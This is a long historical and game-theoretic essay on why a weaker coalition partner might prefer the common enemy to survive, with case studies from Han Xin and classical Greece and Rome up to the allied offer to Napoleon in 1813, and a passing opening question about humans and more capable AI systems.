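# Keeping the Common Enemy Alive: Weaker Allies, Spared Enemies and Rival AI Systems

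## The weaker ally's problem

A weaker ally is a member of a coalition that could not defend itself alone against its strongest partner. While the coalition is fighting a common enemy, the strong partner needs its help and has a reason to treat it well. Victory removes that reason, and the weaker ally may then face a former partner that is stronger than before. Some statesmen and writers have concluded that a weaker ally should sometimes stop short of full victory and leave the common enemy standing. Hiero of Syracuse, an ally of Rome in the third century BC, sent help to Rome's enemy Carthage, apparently for this reason. Historians have looked for the same policy behind the terms that the victors gave France in 1815 and Germany after 1918, and political scientists have built formal models of when it works. A modern version of the question is whether humans, as the weaker party among AI systems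 more capable than they are, should hope that none of those systems wins outright.

### Three powers

In a simple example, three powers called Three, Four and Five have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Strengths add up, the larger total always wins, and no court or police force has authority over them. Any two can therefore defeat the third, since 3 + 4 = 7 is more than 5, 3 + 5 = 8 is more than 4, and 4 + 5 = 9 is more than 3.

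A power is *pivotal* if it can turn a losing side into a winning one by joining it. Here all three powers are equally pivotal, although Five is much stronger than Three. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised an index in 1954 to measure voting power, and it gives all three the same score. If the powers join a side one at a time, a power's score is the share of possible orders in which its arrival takes the total past the winning mark, which is 6 here. The second power to arrive always does this, and each power comes second in two of the six orders, so each scores one third.

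If Three and Four destroy Five, the remaining total is 7. A side then needs more than 3.5 to win, and Four has that alone. Four's score on the index rises to 1 and Three's falls to 0. Three has become *dispensable*, meaning that the others can win and keep their winnings without it.

Dividing Five's strength does not help Three much. If Three and Four share it in proportion to their own strength, Three ends with about 5.1 and Four with about 6.9, so the gap between them grows from 1 to 1.7. To draw level, Three would need 3 of Five's 5 units, and Four, the stronger partner, would have to accept the smaller share. Joining Five against Four would be worse, because Three would end up alone with Five. Game theorists have proved that when powers cannot make binding promises, the weakest will refuse to join the attack.

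Three wants a *counterweight*, a power, friendly or not, whose survival limits what another power can do. The counterweight need not be large. If the victors disarm Five without taking anything for themselves, Three stays pivotal as long as Five keeps a strength of more than 1, because Three and Five together are then stronger than Four. A strength of 2 is close to ideal for Three, which can then beat Five alone and still stop Four with Five's help. If the victors annex provinces instead, the total stays at 12, and Three is safe from Four as long as Four gains less than 2, however much Three takes for itself. Sparing the enemy can therefore go along with quite harsh terms, because what matters to the weaker ally is how much its partner gains.

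The arithmetic leaves out distance, mountains and navies, which may make Three too hard to conquer even when Four is stronger. Three then has *leverage*, meaning something it can withhold from a stronger party or losses it can inflict on it. A dispensable state with enough leverage can live quite safely. The arithmetic only shows when a state can no longer rely on rivalry between others for its safety.

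### Why a promise is not enough

Four might sincerely promise to leave Three alone after the war, but it would make that promise while it needs Three and keep or break it when it no longer does. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a party that will be stronger later cannot make a believable promise to keep today's terms. *The Armed Peace*, by Slantchev and Leventoğlu, starts from the standard case, in which a declining state must either fight a destructive preventive war against a rising one now or wait and accept worse terms later. The weaker ally's position is stranger, because it helps win the victory that makes its partner too strong.

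The international politics theorist Robert Jervis, whom Davis quotes in *Victims of Success?*, argued that however sincere today's leaders are, "they cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path." The balance-of-power theorist Kenneth Waltz applied this point to coalitions, arguing that victory leaves the weaker members "at the mercy of the stronger ones."

A Chinese general named Han Xin received this argument as personal advice in 203 BC. He was fighting for Liu Bang, who was at war with Xiang Yu for control of the empire, and had conquered the eastern kingdom of Qi with his own army. When he asked for a royal title there, Liu Bang, who was under siege, was furious until two advisers whispered that he was in no position to refuse. An envoy from Xiang Yu then told Han Xin that he was alive only because Xiang Yu was, and that he would be next if Xiang Yu fell. Kuai Tong, a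 strategist from Qi, urged him to let both rivals live and take a third of the empire himself. Han Xin declined because Liu Bang had fed and clothed him, and because he thought his services were too great for anyone to take Qi away. He helped destroy Xiang Yu the following year. Liu Bang seized his army right after the battle, moved him to another kingdom, and later arrested and demoted him. In 196 BC Liu Bang's wife, the empress Lü, had him beheaded.

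The story may be too neat, since the traditional account dates from about a century later and whoever composed the speeches knew how it ended. In that account, Han Xin was plotting a revolt when he died, so Liu Bang's suspicion may have had grounds, though the demotion may equally have led to the plot. Liu Bang had also taken troops from Han Xin once while Xiang Yu was still alive, but he immediately had Han Xin raise another army because he still needed the fighting done.

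Winning partners turn on each other less often than the theory suggests, according to Davis, a political scientist who examined the great-power coalitions that won wars between 1814 and 1945. He found one clear case of allies balancing against each other after victory, the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945, and thought that even this owed much to ideology. But he left out small and medium powers, which have the most to fear.

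*Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Phillips and Wolford, 2021) found that a shift of power within a winning coalition was associated with a higher risk of war between the former partners, but only when the defeated side was not too powerful. In its model, a dangerous loser makes the winners' promises to each other credible because each still needs the other's help to contain the loser. This finding is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show whether anyone has deliberately left an enemy strong.

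### Machiavelli's warning

Niccolò Machiavelli gave the classic advice for weaker allies in chapter 21 of *The Prince*, written around 1513. A prince, he wrote, should take care "never to make an alliance with one more powerful than himself" in order to attack others, "unless necessity compels him." If the partner wins, "you are at his discretion." His example is Venice, which joined France against the Duke of Milan in 1499. Machiavelli blamed that alliance for the Venetians' ruin, and a French army crushed them ten years later. He excused Florence because it could not stay out when the Pope and Spain sent armies into Lombardy.

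Machiavelli's warning covers only wars of choice, and it does not tell a prince to betray an ally halfway through. Earlier in the same chapter he recommended taking sides openly when two powerful neighbours fight, because the winner will prey on a neutral. He was surprisingly optimistic about the risk, arguing that the victor will feel indebted and that men are "never so shameless" as to oppress someone who helped them. That confidence is hard to reconcile with what he wrote about Venice. Probably the best reading is that gratitude gives weak protection, worth relying on only when the alternative is none.

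He also advised the stronger side. A ruler with nothing to fear from either of two warring states should join one of them, he argued, because the ruler will then destroy the other with the help of an ally who, "if he had been wise, would have saved him." Afterwards the ally will be in the ruler's power. That is the weaker ally's reason for sparing the enemy, and the stronger ally gains when the weaker one fails to see it.

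### Motives that look alike

A mild peace is poor evidence that anyone reasoned this way, because at least six motives can lead victors to offer similar terms. Each motive, though, calls for a slightly different kind of leniency.

- Staying needed. The weaker ally wants its partner to go on having a use for it. It cares above all that the enemy keeps an army.
- The general balance of power, which Campbell and Burns, in *Balance of Power*, define as an equilibrium that stops any one state from growing strong enough to impose its will on the rest. Any state can hold this motive, including the strongest member of the coalition, and it need not involve fear of a particular ally.
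- Fear of revolution or chaos in the beaten country. This calls for a government that can keep order and does not lose face. A large army is optional.
- The cost of the war. The victors are short of men or money and offer whatever terms will end the fighting. What the enemy does in ten years' time hardly enters into it.
- Trade. A victor that wants its customers back would be happiest with an enemy that is rich and disarmed. Britain's main concern in the reparations dispute of the early 1920s, on Davis's account, was to get the European economy working again.
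- Magnanimity, together with the more calculating wish not to give the loser a grievance. Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary in 1815, expected France to recover whatever the allies did, and thought that a punitive peace would only give it cause for revenge.

These motives can mix. The political scientist Scott Wolford wrote in *The First World War ended with a whimper, not a bang* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) that in 1918 London and Paris wanted to contain Germany and were also wary of the rising power of the United States, their own partner. A strong ally can also use a common enemy to keep weaker allies in line. Tsar Alexander of Russia, one of the strongest allies in 1815, wanted France left strong because a lingering French threat would stop Austria and Prussia from going their own way in central Europe.

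Davis distinguishes two ways of testing a claim about motive. A congruence test checks only whether the outcome matches the prediction, and a mild peace matches the predictions of all six motives. Process tracing examines how the decision was made, using what the people who made it knew, wrote and argued about. For the motive of staying needed, the best evidence would be private dispatches or instructions to envoys, written before the terms were settled, that describe the ally as the danger. It would also be some evidence if a weaker ally softened its demands on the enemy whenever its partner grew stronger, or gave up territory it could have had.

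Public statements are much weaker evidence. *Shifting power, interstate war, and domestic politics* (Wolford and Masumura, 2025) studies Japan after its victory over Russia in 1905, when public anger at the peace treaty turned violent and brought down the government. Japan's leaders insisted that they had averted a serious future threat, but leaders cannot credibly show the public how large an averted danger was. This is even harder for a government that spares an enemy to restrain a friend, because it cannot name the danger without insulting an ally it still depends on. Public silence is therefore not evidence for or against the theory, which makes the theory easy to believe and hard to refute. Where private papers survive and do not mention the ally, that has to count against the theory.

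### A balanced peace and an endless war

An *unsettled rivalry* is a contest that nobody has won and no binding agreement has ended. It may be an armed peace or a war, and either one protects a weaker ally by supplying a counterweight. The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Collections* (2023), explains that weaker powers want to prevent anyone from winning because continued competition gives them relative independence. Competition can continue without war, though. A war between strong neighbours tends to cross the weaker state's land and use up its soldiers, and it can end suddenly in the decisive victory that the weaker state was hoping to avoid. Kuai Tong, who understood this, wanted the two rivals to survive so that none of the three would dare to move first, and then wanted Han Xin to use his position to make them stop fighting.

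People have long disputed whether a balance of power can be kept without wars. Campbell and Burns point out that in the eighteenth century the threat of war maintained the balance, and actual war was sometimes necessary to restore it. Edmund Burke thought the balance had caused "innumerable and fruitless wars." Such critics concluded that its purpose, if any, was to preserve liberty rather than peace.

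An armed peace also carries a risk for Three. Four and Five have 9 between them, and if they stop quarrelling they can make a *settlement over the weaker party's head*, a deal that divides the gains without Three or divides Three itself. Such a deal is less likely while they are at war. The weaker ally therefore needs its strong neighbours to be at peace without becoming friends, but it usually has little control over either outcome.

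### Three questions for any case

Whether sparing the enemy served a weaker ally, in any particular case, depends on the answers to three questions.

A weaker ally's decision to go easy on the enemy matters only if the ally is pivotal, and many small allies never were. If Four has grown to 9 while Five has shrunk to 2, Three can't change the outcome by joining either side. Han Xin clearly was pivotal in 203 BC, since both camps were bidding for him.

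A weaker ally that spares the common enemy holds back effort from a partner still bearing the burden of the war. If the stronger ally notices, it may punish or replace the weaker one, or make its own peace with the enemy first. A partner that never notices is easier to deal with, but the weaker ally's secrecy leaves historians with less evidence.

A spared enemy may stop being useful or become a danger again. Nobody can hold a beaten country's strength at the convenient level of 2. The country may keep shrinking until it no longer restrains anyone, make a separate bargain with the stronger ally, or recover. If its strength grows past 7, it outweighs Three and Four together.

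## Greece and Rome, 404 to 146 BC

### Athens, spared by the stronger ally

In the spring of 404 BC the Athenians were starving. Lysander, a Spartan admiral, had captured their fleet the year before and closed their port, deciding a war that had gone on, with interruptions, since 431. The Athenians sent the politician Theramenes to ask for terms, and the Spartans called their allies to a congress to discuss them. Xenophon, an Athenian who was in his twenties at the time, writes in his *Hellenica* that many of the allies opposed any peace, and that the Corinthians and Thebans in particular wanted Athens destroyed.

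Corinth and Thebes were Sparta's weaker allies, and they seemed to have the most to gain from Athens surviving, yet they wanted it destroyed. The Spartans refused, saying they would not enslave a city that had done so much for Greece in its greatest danger, the Persian invasions earlier in the century. Athens survived, but it had to pull down its long walls and those of its port, give up its empire, take back its exiles and surrender all but twelve ships.

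Xenophon gives only the Spartans' public reason for sparing Athens. Plutarch, in *Lysander* (1916 translation), adds that a Theban named Erianthus proposed razing Athens and leaving the land to sheep, and that the allied leaders relented after a man from Phocis sang them a chorus of Euripides at a banquet. Polyaenus, who collected military tricks in the second century AD, gives a third version, in which Lysander uses the counterweight argument against Thebes, Sparta's weaker ally. He argues that destroying Athens would make neighbouring Thebes a more formidable enemy to Sparta, whereas an Athens under loyal tyrants could keep watch on the Thebans.

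Polyaenus wrote more than five hundred years after the event, in a book meant to display cunning, so his account alone is weak evidence. But Sparta's conduct fits his account quite well. Lysander put Athens under thirty oligarchs, and a Spartan garrison of seven hundred men soon arrived at Athenian expense.

That outcome also makes the Theban demand look less foolish. A beaten enemy helps the weaker ally only if it can act against the stronger one, and an Athens with a Spartan garrison added to Sparta's strength. Thebes seems to have understood this, because once Athens had survived, Thebes worked to get the Spartans out. It sheltered democrats exiled by the oligarchs, and they marched home from Theban territory and defeated the oligarchs in battle. When the Spartan king Pausanias led an army to Athens in 403, the Thebans and Corinthians refused to go with him. Pausanias, who disliked Lysander's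 arrangements, let the democracy return.

By 395 Thebes was expecting a Spartan attack, and its envoys went to Athens to ask for help. The speech Xenophon gives them lists the complaints of allies Sparta no longer needed. They said that Corinth and the others had shared all the dangers and expenses of the war, but Sparta had given them no share of the territory, honour or captured treasure. The cities that Sparta had "freed" from Athens now had to put up with both Spartan governors and Lysander's oligarchies. The Athenians voted unanimously to help. Thrasybulus, who had commanded the returning exiles, pointed out that Athens' port still had no walls, and that Athens would be doing Thebes a greater favour than it had received, since the Thebans had merely declined to march against it in 403.

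The alliance worked almost at once. Lysander died attacking the Boeotian town of Haliartus, and when Pausanias arrived with the main army the Thebans were badly frightened. The Athenians reached them the next day. The Corinthians had not joined Pausanias, and his other allies were serving without enthusiasm. He asked for a truce to collect his dead and went home. Corinth soon joined the war against Sparta. Persia, whose money had paid for Sparta's victory over Athens, was already fighting the Spartans in Asia Minor.

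Sparta had Athens at its mercy in 404 and could decide its fate without Corinth and Thebes, so their bad advice to destroy the city did them no harm. If Sparta had followed it, the two cities would have faced Sparta in 395 without the Athenian army that turned Pausanias back. They had Athens as a counterweight only because Sparta spared it and then failed to keep control of it.

*Of the Balance of Power* (1752), by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, takes reversals like these as proof that the Greeks knew the principle well. Athens supported Thebes against Sparta until the Thebans won a crushing victory at Leuctra in 371, then went over to the Spartans. The Athenians said they did so out of generosity, but Hume thought they were jealous of the winners. Hume also believed that the Persians had prolonged their empire by nearly a century by following the advice of the Athenian exile Alcibiades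 and always backing the weaker Greek side. Persian policy was less consistent than that. The king funded Sparta's outright victory in 404, and in 395 Theban envoys asked how Sparta was treating him any better than if he had fought on the Athenian side.

### Hiero's grain

Hiero II, king of Syracuse in eastern Sicily, became Rome's ally after Rome defeated him. In 264 BC he joined the Carthaginians, his city's old enemies, to drive a band of former mercenaries out of Messana, on the strait facing Italy. Rome sent an army to help the mercenaries and beat him in the first battle. The next year he made peace, paid an indemnity and accepted a small kingdom in the south-east of the island. Rome and Carthage kept fighting for Sicily until Carthage gave up in 241.

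Carthage could not pay its mercenaries, and they rebelled. Most of its African subjects joined them, then the garrison of Sardinia, and finally the cities of Utica and Hippacritae, which had been loyal until then. A storm sank the supply ships the Carthaginians were relying on, and the rebels laid siege to Carthage. The city appealed to its friends, and Hiero, who had answered every request since the start of the revolt, now gave more readily than ever. His aid was probably grain.

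Polybius explains Hiero's reasons in *The Histories* (translation of 1922). Hiero believed that Carthage had to survive if he was to keep both his Sicilian lands and his friendship with Rome, and he did not want the stronger power to get everything it aimed at without effort. A Rome with no rival would have had little reason to remain his friend. Polybius approved, and drew the general rule that one should never help a state become so powerful that nobody dares dispute with it even over "acknowledged rights."

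But in his next sentences Polybius says that Rome was helping Carthage too. The Carthaginians had caught five hundred Italian traders supplying the rebels, and after a quarrel the Romans recovered them by negotiation. The Romans were so pleased that they returned their remaining prisoners from the First Punic War. They let merchants export to Carthage and forbade trade with its enemies. They also declined the rebels' invitation to occupy Sardinia and Utica's offer to surrender to them. Hiero could therefore help Carthage without defying Rome. Eckstein (1985), in *Polybius, Syracuse, and the Politics of Accommodation*, suggests that Hiero may simply have been following Roman policy.

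Hiero's later conduct is Eckstein's other ground for doubt. In 237, just after Rome had fallen out with Carthage again, Hiero brought an enormous gift of grain to Rome. He also strongly backed the Romans in the war against Hannibal, which began in 218, when a ruler devoted to the balance of power should have helped Carthage or at least stayed out. This argument is not decisive, because Hannibal spent the first years of that war destroying Roman armies in Italy, and a king who feared any single winner could reasonably have decided that Rome now needed help. But prudence alone would have led the king of a small state with Roman forces on the same island to do the same.

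Polybius is also a poor source for Hiero's motives. He wrote nearly a century later, cites no letter or speech, and liked to present Hiero as a model of rational statesmanship. Eckstein shows that he simplified his account of an earlier decision. Polybius says Hiero made peace in 263 because he calculated that Rome was the stronger side, but omits what other ancient writers report, that a Roman army was camped outside Syracuse and the citizens were tired of the war. He may have simplified Hiero's motives over the grain in the same way.

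Hiero was certainly capable of reasoning that Carthage was useful to him, since he had once used an enemy to get rid of unreliable friends. Polybius says that early in his career Hiero led an army against the men who held Messana, kept his citizen troops back, and let the enemy slaughter his mutinous mercenaries. He then went home and hired new ones. The motive is plausible, but his sending grain does not prove it.

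Whatever Hiero intended, his help was probably not what saved Carthage. Polybius credits the city's friends in general, and Rome's restraint must have mattered far more than Sicilian grain, because Rome could have had Utica and Sardinia for the asking. Rome changed its mind as soon as the revolt was over. When the mercenaries from Sardinia invited it again, it accepted, treated Carthage's preparations to recover the island as a threat to itself, and declared war. Carthage was too exhausted to fight, so it gave up Sardinia and paid another 1,200 talents.

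Carthage, which Hiero had helped to keep alive as a counterweight to Rome, did recover, and its recovery ruined Syracuse. Hiero died in 215, past the age of ninety, the year after Hannibal's victory at Cannae. His fifteen-year-old grandson Hieronymus went over to Carthage for a promise of half of Sicily and was soon demanding all of it. The Carthaginians agreed to whatever he asked, which suggests that they did not expect to keep their promises. His subjects murdered him after thirteen months, but the city stayed in the war on Carthage's side, and the Romans took it. Hiero had kept Syracuse peaceful for half a century by never giving Rome cause to doubt him. If he did want a strong Carthage to balance Rome, he hid it so well that his grandson could see Carthage as simply a better master.

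### Hume's fools

Hume praised Hiero as "the only prince we meet with in the Roman history" who seemed to understand the balance of power. He thought Masinissa of Numidia, Attalus of Pergamon and Prusias of Bithynia, kings who helped Rome or profited from its wars, never suspected that they were "forging their own chains." He criticized the republics of Rhodes and Achaea almost as harshly. Ancient writers praised both for their wisdom, although they had helped Rome against the kings of Macedon and Syria. Hume judged Philip V of Macedon even more harshly. Philip stayed neutral until Hannibal was winning, then promised to help him conquer Italy in exchange for help conquering Greece.

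Hume, writing in 1752, judged these rulers with hindsight, and he anticipated that objection. He replied that the danger was not hard to see at the time, and cited a speech that Polybius attributes to Agelaus, a Greek politician from Naupactus, who warned a congress of Greek states that the winner of the war in Italy would not stop there. Polybius thought that beating Hannibal first emboldened the Romans to reach for Greece and Asia. But in his own outline they first crossed to Illyria, on the Greek side of the Adriatic, well before that war, so Carthage had not kept Rome out of the east altogether even while it was strong.

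Hume thought that a simple treaty between Carthage and Masinissa, whose kingdom lay next to it, would have shut the Romans out of Africa and "preserved liberty to mankind." Livy, in *The History of Rome*, shows why Masinissa had no interest in such a treaty. In 171, as Rome prepared for war with King Perseus of Macedon, the son of Philip V, Masinissa sent the Romans grain and was getting ready to send elephants and one of his sons. He reckoned that a Roman victory would leave things as they were, since Rome did not allow him to attack Carthage, but that a Roman defeat would remove Carthage's only protection and "all Africa would be his."

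Masinissa wanted Carthage's land, and Rome was in his way. He was not afraid of being left alone with Rome. Carthage now depended on Rome, its conqueror, to restrain Rome's old ally, a smaller power that was hungrier for land. Livy's account of private calculations deserves the same suspicion as Polybius's account of Hiero, but Masinissa's behaviour supports it. Rome's protection of Carthage eventually lapsed, and Masinissa won a large victory over the Carthaginians not long before he died.

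Polybius calls Masinissa the most fortunate king of the age. He reigned for more than sixty years, made barren land productive, and died in 148 at ninety, leaving a four-year-old son. His dynasty kept a kingdom for another century, until Julius Caesar annexed most of it in 46 BC. Hume was right that helping Rome conquer others led to subjection, but Masinissa did not live to suffer it, and kings have seldom refused land out of concern for their great-grandchildren. Hume judged him by the liberty of the whole Mediterranean, which Masinissa was not trying to protect.

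### The men who wanted neither side to win

Livy reports that in the same year, 171, the common people in almost all the Greek cities favoured Perseus. Some politicians were for Rome, out of admiration or because they hoped that it would give them power at home. Others flattered Perseus, or were so deep in debt that any upheaval looked like an improvement. A third group, which Livy calls the most respectable and sensible men, preferred Rome to Perseus if they had to have a master. Given a free choice, they wanted neither side to grow stronger by overthrowing the other, and hoped for a lasting peace between equals in which each power would protect the helpless from the other.

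No other ancient passage states the weaker side's hope so exactly. The third party wanted an armed peace, not a prolonged war, and did not treat the two powers as equally good masters. Its members did nothing to bring that peace about. Livy says that they watched the other two parties quarrel "in safety and in silence", so it is unclear how anyone knew what they thought.

Livy wrote about a century and a half later and took much of his eastern history from Polybius, sometimes paraphrasing him closely. Polybius would have known such men well, because he came from among them. He was a politician in the Achaean League, a federation of cities in southern Greece. In the autumn of 170, his faction met to decide what to do about the war. His father Lycortas wanted to help neither side. Another leader, Archon, advised them to act as circumstances required and give their enemies no excuse to accuse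 them of disloyalty to Rome. Polybius sided with Archon against his father. As the League's cavalry commander, he then went to offer the Roman general the League's full army.

Somebody in that room very probably held the opinion that Livy reports. But Polybius had good reason to remember the men who held it as sensible and harmless, and the flattering description may well be his. He was harsher when he reviewed the war afterwards, listing among those who incurred blame the people who disliked seeing the whole world fall under one government and yet "took absolutely no active steps" for either side.

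A Roman speech gives better evidence. In 167 the Senate debated whether to punish Rhodes, and Marcus Cato spoke in its defence. Aulus Gellius copied out part of the speech three centuries later in *Noctes Atticae*. Cato said that the Rhodians had probably not wanted Rome to win as completely as it did, and that many other peoples had felt the same. Some of them, he said, did not want to see Rome disgraced, but feared that "if there were no one of whom we stood in dread", the Romans would do whatever they chose. Cato was guessing at motives and pleading a case, and no Rhodian document confirms him. But he was speaking within about a year of the victory, so Greek historians can't have made this motive up after the event. His audience knew the Rhodians, and he thought it believable that a friend of Rome had wanted a less complete Roman victory.

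### Rhodes pays for a wish

Rhodes came closest to acting on it. Gruen (1975), in *Rome and Rhodes in the Second Century B.C.*, describes the island at its peak in the twenty years before the war, when it had the best fleet in the Aegean and controlled most of Lycia and Caria on the mainland opposite. Rome had assigned it those lands for helping to defeat Antiochus III of Syria. By Polybius's count, the Rhodians had worked alongside Rome for nearly 140 years without signing an alliance. He explains that they avoided binding themselves with oaths so that every king and state would have some hope of winning their support.

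That policy works only when there are at least two powers whose support is worth seeking. In 168, while Perseus was still fighting Rome, the Rhodians sent envoys to offer to mediate. By the time the Senate heard them, the Roman army had destroyed his at Pydna. The senators replied that if Rhodes had cared about the Greeks, it would have intervened when Perseus was plundering them, but it had waited until he was trapped. They inferred the motive from the timing, much as a modern historian would.

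The inference may have been unfair. Rhodes was a trading island and had its own reasons to want a war in the Aegean to end. According to Polybius, a Roman general had also taken a Rhodian envoy aside in 169 and said he was surprised that Rhodes did not try to end the fighting, though it is unclear which of two wars the general meant. Gruen thinks it wildly implausible that the Rhodians seriously considered imposing a peace by force. He also shows that both sides badly distorted the story afterwards. Later Roman writers invented an insolent Rhodian speech to the Senate, supposedly given a year earlier, and Livy repeated it. The Rhodians who came to Rome to apologise blamed a few pro-Macedonian politicians, notably Deinon and Polyaratus, and Polybius, then a detainee in Rome, was well placed to pick up their version. The letters the Romans intercepted showed at most that Perseus had urged some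 Rhodians to press for peace.

Rome reacted far more harshly than an offer of mediation warranted. One of the praetors, who ranked just below the consuls, urged the people to declare war on Rhodes, and a tribune named Antony had to drag him off the speaker's platform. The Rhodian envoys put on mourning clothes and went from house to house in tears. The Senate settled for a bitter rebuke, and the Rhodians were so relieved that they voted Rome a crown worth ten thousand gold pieces and begged for the alliance they had long avoided. The Senate then freed all the Lycians and Carians it had assigned to Rhodes after the war with Antiochus.

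Theodor Mommsen, the nineteenth-century historian, put Rhodes's loss of the mainland at 120 talents a year. Rome also made the island of Delos a free port, and Rhodes's harbour dues fell from a million drachmas to 150,000. Both figures go back to a speech by the Rhodian envoy Astymedes, who was pleading for mercy and had no reason to understate them. But the senators could check them fairly easily, and even half that fall would have been ruinous for a state that depended on its harbour. Rome finally granted the alliance in 165, according to a modern commentary on Polybius's *Histories*.

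Rhodes was not pivotal in 168 because its navy could do little about a war that armies were deciding in the Macedonian hills. It offered to mediate, which made it look disloyal to Rome and did not come close to saving Perseus. Mediation might have been worth more to both sides earlier in the war, when the Romans were doing badly. By 168 Rhodes could annoy Rome without restraining it, which is about the worst position from which to try to keep a common enemy alive.

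### Pergamon, loyal and suspected

Eumenes II of Pergamon, a kingdom in western Asia Minor, had done the opposite. The son of Hume's Attalus, he went to Rome in person in 172 to urge the Senate to make war on Perseus. On his way home he barely survived an assassination attempt at Delphi, which the Romans blamed on Perseus. His troops fought beside the Romans in Greece, but by the end of the war the Romans suspected him of treason. He was said to have bargained secretly with Perseus, asking 1,500 talents to arrange a peace.

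Polybius believed that some such haggling took place. Mommsen called the tale a fabrication, and "a very silly one", since it had Eumenes risking the work of many years for a little money, and no proof turned up in Perseus's papers. Gruen notes that Rome never officially charged Eumenes, though one later Greek historian mentions documents that were supposed to show an alliance between the two kings. Either Eumenes realised four years too late that Perseus was useful to him alive, or the story is false and Rome turned on its most faithful ally as soon as it no longer needed him.

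The Senate went about it indirectly. When the king's brother Attalus came to Rome with congratulations, leading Romans encouraged him to ask for a kingdom of his own. Eumenes had sent his doctor, Stratius, to watch him. Stratius pointed out that Attalus already had a king's power without the title, that he would inherit the crown from a sick man with no recognised son, and that a family quarrel would endanger the kingdom when the Gauls of central Asia Minor were about to attack. Attalus took his advice and asked the Senate only for two Thracian cities, Aenus and Maronea, and for envoys to restrain the Gauls. The senators promised him the cities, expecting him to come back privately to ask for a kingdom. When he left without doing so, they declared the two cities free before he was out of Italy. They did send the envoys, but Polybius hints that their instructions were not what Attalus had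 asked for.

The remaining kings now competed to denounce one another. Prusias II of Bithynia, Perseus's brother-in-law, had sat out the war, expecting to make peace with whichever side won. According to Polybius, he was pressing charges against Eumenes before the Senate a few years later. When Prusias was in danger from his own son in 149, Rome sent three commissioners to settle the matter. One had gout, another's skull was badly scarred by a falling tile, and people thought the third was the stupidest man in Rome. Cato remarked that the mission had no feet, head or intelligence. Rome would have chosen its commissioners more carefully if it had still had a rival in the region.

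Pergamon survived as a kingdom until its last king left it to Rome in his will in 133. After Pydna, Rome no longer needed Eumenes against Macedon, but he kept his throne because his brother would not betray him and because attacking a famous ally without proof would have looked bad.

Keeping quiet did not protect people either. After the battle, pro-Roman politicians from all over Greece hurried to the Roman commanders with lists of their opponents. The intercepted letters contained nothing definite against any Achaean, and the Roman general privately disbelieved the charges. Rome still took about a thousand Achaeans to Italy. One of them was Polybius, who had voted to help Rome and had offered it an army, and he spent some seventeen years there.

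### Carthage, 146 BC

By the middle of the century Carthage was no longer a counterweight to anybody. It had lost Spain and its fleet to Rome, and was losing territory to Masinissa. When Rome went to war with it in 149, the Carthaginians handed over hostages and promised to obey every order. Polybius, whom the Romans had just summoned, heard this at Corfu, concluded that the war was over and sailed home. The consuls then demanded the city's weapons, and after receiving them ordered the Carthaginians to abandon the city. The Carthaginians shut their gates and held out for three years. Masinissa's son Gulussa fought on the Roman side, and urged the commander, Scipio Aemilianus, to finish before a new consul arrived to take the credit.

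Polybius reports Greek opinions of Rome's destruction of Carthage without making clear which he shared. Some Greeks thought it sensible and far-sighted of the Romans to get rid of a city that had so often fought them for supremacy. Others said that Rome used to fight only until its opponents gave in and accepted its orders. In their view, it had first departed from this policy when it wiped out the Macedonian royal house, and had now been merciless to people who had already submitted to everything. This second opinion is close to what Cato had said the Rhodians feared. But Rome's brutality could also be explained by fear rather than a lack of restraint, because many Romans still dreaded Carthage, even though it could do little to them.

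Cato, the most outspoken of the Romans who feared Carthage, spent his last years demanding its destruction, although he had earlier defended Rhodes for wanting Rome to have someone to fear. Later writers report that Scipio Nasica, a former consul, argued that Rome should leave Carthage standing because fear of a rival kept the Romans disciplined at home and fair to their subjects. Historians disagree about whether Nasica said this or whether moralists attributed it to him after the Republic had begun to fall apart. If he did, the best argument for sparing the enemy came from inside the strongest state, as it had in 404, but this time Rome rejected it.

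Scipio took Carthage in 146 and burned it. The Achaean League had gone to war over its right to control Sparta, and in the same year another Roman army crushed it and destroyed Corinth. Polybius thought the Greeks more pitiable than the Carthaginians, because the Greeks had to live with their disaster while the Carthaginians perished at once.

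## France, 1813 to 1815

Britain had spared France once before, at the expense of its own ally. In the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701, Britain, the Dutch and the Austrian Habsburgs fought to take the throne of Spain from Philip, a grandson of Louis XIV of France, and give it to Archduke Charles of Austria. In April 1711 Charles's brother, the Emperor Joseph, died of smallpox and left no son. Charles inherited Austria, and victory would now have given him Spain as well. British ministers secretly came to terms with France, and in May 1712 they sent their general, the Duke of Ormonde, secret orders not to fight. The French beat the remaining allies at Denain two months later. Under the peace of Utrecht in 1713 Philip kept Spain in return for giving up his claim to France, and Britain kept Gibraltar and Minorca. Charles's inheritance gave Britain a good reason to stop, but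 probably not its original one, because the Tory government that took office in 1710 wanted to end a very expensive war and had begun talking to the French before Joseph died. Britain was also not a weaker ally with much to fear from Austria, whose war it was helping to pay for.

### Austria between Napoleon and Russia

In 1813 Austria had reason to fear both its ally France and its potential ally Russia. Napoleon had beaten Austria in four wars, and in 1810 Emperor Francis had married his daughter Marie Louise to him. An Austrian corps fought on the French side when Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812. After the invasion collapsed, the Russian army advanced into Germany, and Prussia changed sides to join it. Francis's foreign minister, Metternich, offered to mediate. Austria would remain Napoleon's dependant if he recovered, but if Russia destroyed him, it would dominate central Europe and no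 western power would be strong enough to force it out.

Both sides needed Austria that summer. Much of this account comes from the British dispatches published in Webster's *British Diplomacy 1813-1815* (1921), so the other governments' motives mostly appear as British diplomats understood them. Lord Cathcart, the ambassador to Russia, offered money to bribe Austrian statesmen. Castlereagh, in London, worried that the continental powers would make peace without Britain. In June, Austria promised in the Treaty of Reichenbach to fight if Napoleon refused a list of terms. One was that Russia, Prussia and Austria would divide the Duchy of Warsaw, the Polish state he had created. The Prussians hid this treaty from the British envoys. Napoleon refused the terms, Austria declared war in August, and in October the allies beat him at Leipzig.

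### The offer from Frankfurt

By November 1813 the allied governments had reached Frankfurt, close to the Rhine, and had not decided whether to cross it. Metternich sent Napoleon an offer through a captured French diplomat, the Baron de Saint-Aignan. Napoleon could remain emperor and France could keep its "natural frontiers" of the Rhine, the Alps and the Pyrenees. He would lose Spain, Holland, most of Italy and everything in Germany east of the Rhine, but keep Belgium, the Rhineland and Savoy, which would still have left France larger than it had been under any of its kings.

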